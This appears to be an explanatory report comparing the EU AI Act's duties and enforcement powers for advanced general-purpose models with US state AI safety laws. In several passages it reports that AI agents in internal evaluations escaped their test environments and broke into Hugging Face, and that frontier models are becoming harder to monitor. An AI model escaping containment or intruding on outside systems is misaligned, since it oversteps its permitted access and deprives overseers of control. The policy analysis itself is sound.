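The EU's AI Act also leaves developers to write their own safety frameworks, but it lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, decide that a framework is not good enough. The AI Office receives unredacted reports on the most advanced models, and the Commission can test the models and restrict their sale in Europe. No state agency has comparable powers under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. However, the public has less of a right to read what developers file with the AI Office.

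### Two levels of duty

The Act calls developers "providers". The official text of the lower level, the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the AI Office on request
- tell businesses that build on the model enough to understand its capabilities and limits
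- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk. The three state laws have no counterpart to the duties on copyright and training content.

The higher level of duties applies only to models with systemic risk. Their providers must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55 also requires them to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attackers.

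A model belongs to the higher level if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law firm Steptoe explains that the Act presumes this above 10^25 training operations, and that the Commission can also designate other models. That is a tenth of the states' threshold, and there is no revenue test. (The guideline for counting as general-purpose at all is far lower. The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts it at 10^23 operations for models that generate language, images or video.)

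The example developer's model used 3×10^26 operations, 30 times the EU threshold for systemic risk. If the company offers the model in the EU, it must meet both levels of duty. Those duties would still apply if its revenue were only $300 million, but most of the state duties would not. A rival that reached the same capabilities with 9×10^25 operations would fall outside all three state laws, even though its model used nine times the EU threshold.

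The EU also counts more kinds of harm, which CSIS lists as including disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental damage. These harms don't have to reach a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

### From the framework to the incident report

Article 55 gives no test for deciding whether a risk is small enough. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document written by independent experts that the Commission has endorsed as an adequate way to show compliance. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety and security chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

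Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a company starts with a framework that describes when it will run lighter tests, its criteria for accepting a risk, the safeguards required for each risk tier, and who is responsible. Beyond what the state laws require, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far, and describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead. It must settle the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days.

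The company chooses its own criteria for accepting a risk, but it must justify them. For the main risks, the Code requires measurable tiers based at least partly on what the model can do. A tier defined by "meaningful" help to novices, with no published test, would fit that requirement poorly unless the company gave the AI Office the numbers privately. If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead.

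The company then runs a full assessment before release and puts the results in a model report, which the AI Office should have by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may send an interim version and complete the report up to 15 business days later. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and when that reasoning would no longer hold. California requires a developer's transparency report to include only summaries of the assessments and their results.

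Signatories to the Code must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, calling outside testing of very capable models an obligation of the AI Act. But CSIS points out that the text of the Act does not mandate third-party evaluations. A company that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that thorough internal testing is enough.

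The EU review is more demanding than the American one, and simply rereading the framework would not satisfy it. It is due every 12 months from the model's release, or sooner if the company has reason to think its framework is failing. A near miss involving another company's similar model can be such a reason. As Samwald and colleagues describe the review, the company must assess whether the framework suits its models now and over the next 12 months. It must also list every departure from the framework since the last review, with reasons, and include a remediation plan if more departures are likely.

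The deadlines for a first report on a serious incident depend on the harm. They run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

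The second deadline would cover a theft of weights that hurts nobody and, very likely, the Hugging Face intrusion, both of which the state laws probably miss. OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion by 25 July 2026, five days after linking it to its own agents. According to ECO, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents of this type to the AI Office.

Publication is the last and least important duty. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model report only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive details.

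### Who signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists twenty-one companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer of leading models, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, is on the list.

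A company that refuses to sign the Code still has the duties and must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* says that, in practice, the company files a report on how it intends to comply, through the same confidential platform that signatories use for their frameworks. Meta can therefore use a different method, but it cannot rely on a text the Commission has already endorsed and has to persuade the AI Office that its method works.

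Signing the Code also has limited legal effect. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A breach of the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act either, although a signatory that ignored the Code would need another way to show that it had met its duties.

### What the AI Office can question

A company usually violates the American rules when its actions don't match what it wrote, while it violates the European rules when its actions don't meet the Act's requirements. The table applies both tests to events from the example developer's history, assuming the developer has signed the Code.

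| What happened | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The company set its cyber threshold at 38 of 40 tasks and released a model that solved 37 without extra safeguards | No violation, since it followed its protocol | The AI Office can ask for the reasoning, and the Commission can find that the company failed to reduce a systemic risk |
| Testers stopped on day nine of 14, but the model was plainly harmless | Broken protocol, probably with a small fine | A departure that the next review must record, but perhaps no breach of Article 55 |
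| The transparency report states only that "the results supported release" | The attorney general would need a subpoena to see the score | The AI Office should already have the score in the model report |

The first row gives the strongest argument for the European approach. A developer gains little by writing a lax threshold if the regulator can reject it. Developers also have less reason to write vaguely, because saying "we will consider appropriate safeguards" doesn't protect them if the regulator finds the safeguards inadequate.

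For the duty in the second row, a state attorney general only has to count the days, while the Commission has to judge whether a company's safety work was adequate, which is harder to prove and easier to contest in court.

The timing of reports also differs. In the example developer's 2027 calendar, a board committee raised the cyber threshold on 28 May, and the public learned of it on 1 July. If the committee's approval made the new framework final, the AI Office should have received the full text by 4 June, with a changelog explaining how and why it had changed. The developer released the model on 8 June, only 11 days after the committee's decision, so the two-week rule might have delayed the release, though the Code does not make clear whether this rule covers updates.

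The AI Office does not license models, however. The company would not have had to wait for an answer before the release.

### Fines in place of an oath

The EU AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models do not require an officer to swear to anything. When the Commission requests information, the people legally authorised to represent the company must supply it, according to the consolidated text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). Lawyers may answer on the company's behalf, but the company remains "fully responsible" if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

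The sanction is a fine on the company. The European Commission's *Article 101* covers false or incomplete answers that are intentional or negligent, so the Commission does not have to prove that anyone lied. This is close to New York's test, which exempts a false statement only if it was honest and reasonable. Covering incomplete answers goes further. If the AI Office asks for every cyber test of a model, and the company reports one run in which the model solved 17 tasks but leaves out a second in which it solved 24, the answer breaks the rule even though everything in it is true.

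The European rule is also narrower because it covers what a company tells the Commission but not what its chief executive tells an interviewer, whereas New York's ban covers both kinds of statement.

The EU AI Act's fines for incorrect answers should do more than a perjury clause to make companies check what they tell regulators, because the fines are large and carelessness is enough for liability. They do less to deter the rare officer who knows of a serious breach and decides to hide it, since the company pays the fine and the officer faces no penalty under the Act. The Act also relies mainly on regulators' requests for information, so a regulator that does not know about a second test run has to word its request broadly enough to include it.

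### The Commission's powers and the largest fine

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before the first of these dates have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's main powers, as they appear in Osborne Clarke's text, are these:

1. It can request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance.
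2. If the information is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the source code.
3. It can require a company to comply with its duties or, after an evaluation has raised serious concern, to reduce a risk.
4. It can have the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and if the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and businesses that build on a model can file complaints.

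The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the example developer, with a turnover of $2 billion, the maximum is $60 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million figure applies, so smaller companies face a maximum that is a larger share of their turnover. For example, a company with a turnover of $300 million could be fined up to €15 million, although 3% of its turnover is only $9 million.

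A $60 million fine is 60 times California's maximum for one violation. In the earlier example, a company gained $10 million by skipping a test and had a 20% chance of losing a case. If it faced the $60 million maximum, its expected fine would rise from $0.2 million to $12 million, enough on its own to make the shortcut unprofitable. But the Commission has to consider the gravity and duration of a breach, and one skipped test would hardly justify the full amount. At a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine is $1.2 million, and skipping the test is profitable again.

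Losing access to the EU market could cost a developer more than any fine. If the example developer earned a quarter of its revenue in the EU, three months without sales there would cost it $125 million, about twice the maximum fine.

### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The first went to developers of advanced models and covered safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content or joined the AI Office's informal talks. The Commission has not named the recipients.

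Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date seems more likely, because Mätzler is a lawyer who represents providers before the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient into thinking a reply is optional. Under the Act's rules on AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple request" and risks a fine only if its answer is wrong or misleading. The article on general-purpose models makes no such distinction, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply, so a company that ignores one of these letters risks a fine.

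In September, after the summer's incidents, a Commission spokesperson said it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, adds that the Commission was building secure environments to test models itself.

The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. Virkkunen dated this to the Friday before ECO's report of 9 November, while Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the contact to October. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had replied by 24 November,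 according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* (2026).

Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. No fine or restriction is known so far.

A formal case would raise the hard question of whether the Act covers internal testing. The Act exempts some research before a model reaches the market, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal evaluation. But Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development, and Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission would have the better argument if a company was testing a model it already sold, but the outcome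 is much less certain for an unreleased model.

### Objections to the European approach

Cost is the most familiar objection, and reliable figures are hard to find. Arranging outside evaluations, defining tiers for several risks and writing a long report on each model all take skilled staff, who are scarce. But any company that trains a model with 10^25 operations already has a large budget, and signatories do not have to repeat assessments that are still valid. The Code also allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies. The burden seems modest for the example developer, but it will be greater for new entrants if falling computing costs bring many ordinary models above the threshold.

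The AI Office's capacity is a more serious problem. The office can now draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. But access to a 200-page model report helps only if someone can tell whether its tests were any good. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil-society groups and researchers complain that the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

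Virkkunen's account supports the letter. She told reporters that the AI Office had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Through a confidential channel, the regulator learns only what the company has noticed and chosen to report. Wider reporting duties are better than the states' narrow ones, but they do not replace outside checks.

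Europeans cannot read the model reports, so critics can also object that the public cannot tell whether the AI Office overlooks an obvious flaw. The best reply is that California's law already requires the largest American developers to publish their protocols and transparency reports, which anyone in Europe can read. That requirement does not cover a developer that falls below the state thresholds but above the EU's. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool, which lets employees correct what their company has filed.

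The absence of fines is weak evidence either way. The Commission has had its powers for only a few months, and its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal compliance talks as its first choice, with formal powers for cases where talks are not sufficient. Still, strong legal powers do not guarantee fast action. California sued OpenAI in November under decades-old laws while the Commission was waiting for answers to its questions. The Commission also faces pressure that a state attorney general does not, since Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

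### One set of documents for both systems

A developer can use most of the same work to comply with the EU Code and SB 53. METR drew its example framework mainly from the Code and secondarily from sources that include SB 53, so a single document can address both. The table shows where the example developer would need to do more.

| Document | How far one version can serve | What remains separate |
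|---|---|---|
| Framework or protocol | Mostly | The EU version needs forecasts and a wider range of risks, and the states require publication |
| Report on each model | The same tests can support both | The AI Office gets the full reasoning, while the public gets a summary |
| Yearly review | A review that meets the Code should satisfy the states | The EU's 12 months run from the model's release, so the company should work to the earlier date |
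| Incident reports | The same internal log | Different definitions, recipients and deadlines |
| Training summary and copyright policy | No | EU only |
| New York's disclosure statement and the Illinois audit | No | States only |

Using one framework for both the EU and California increases a developer's legal exposure, because commitments written to satisfy EU regulators become enforceable in California. A cautious lawyer might therefore keep two documents and put as little as possible in the California one.

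OpenAI may already have run into this problem. The four categories of risk in its Frontier Governance Framework (cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation) match the four that every signatory to the EU Code must assess. Unlike SB 53, the Code also requires tiers for them. If the Midas Project's allegation about missing tiers is right, California could fine OpenAI for breaking a commitment that the company probably wrote with the EU in mind.
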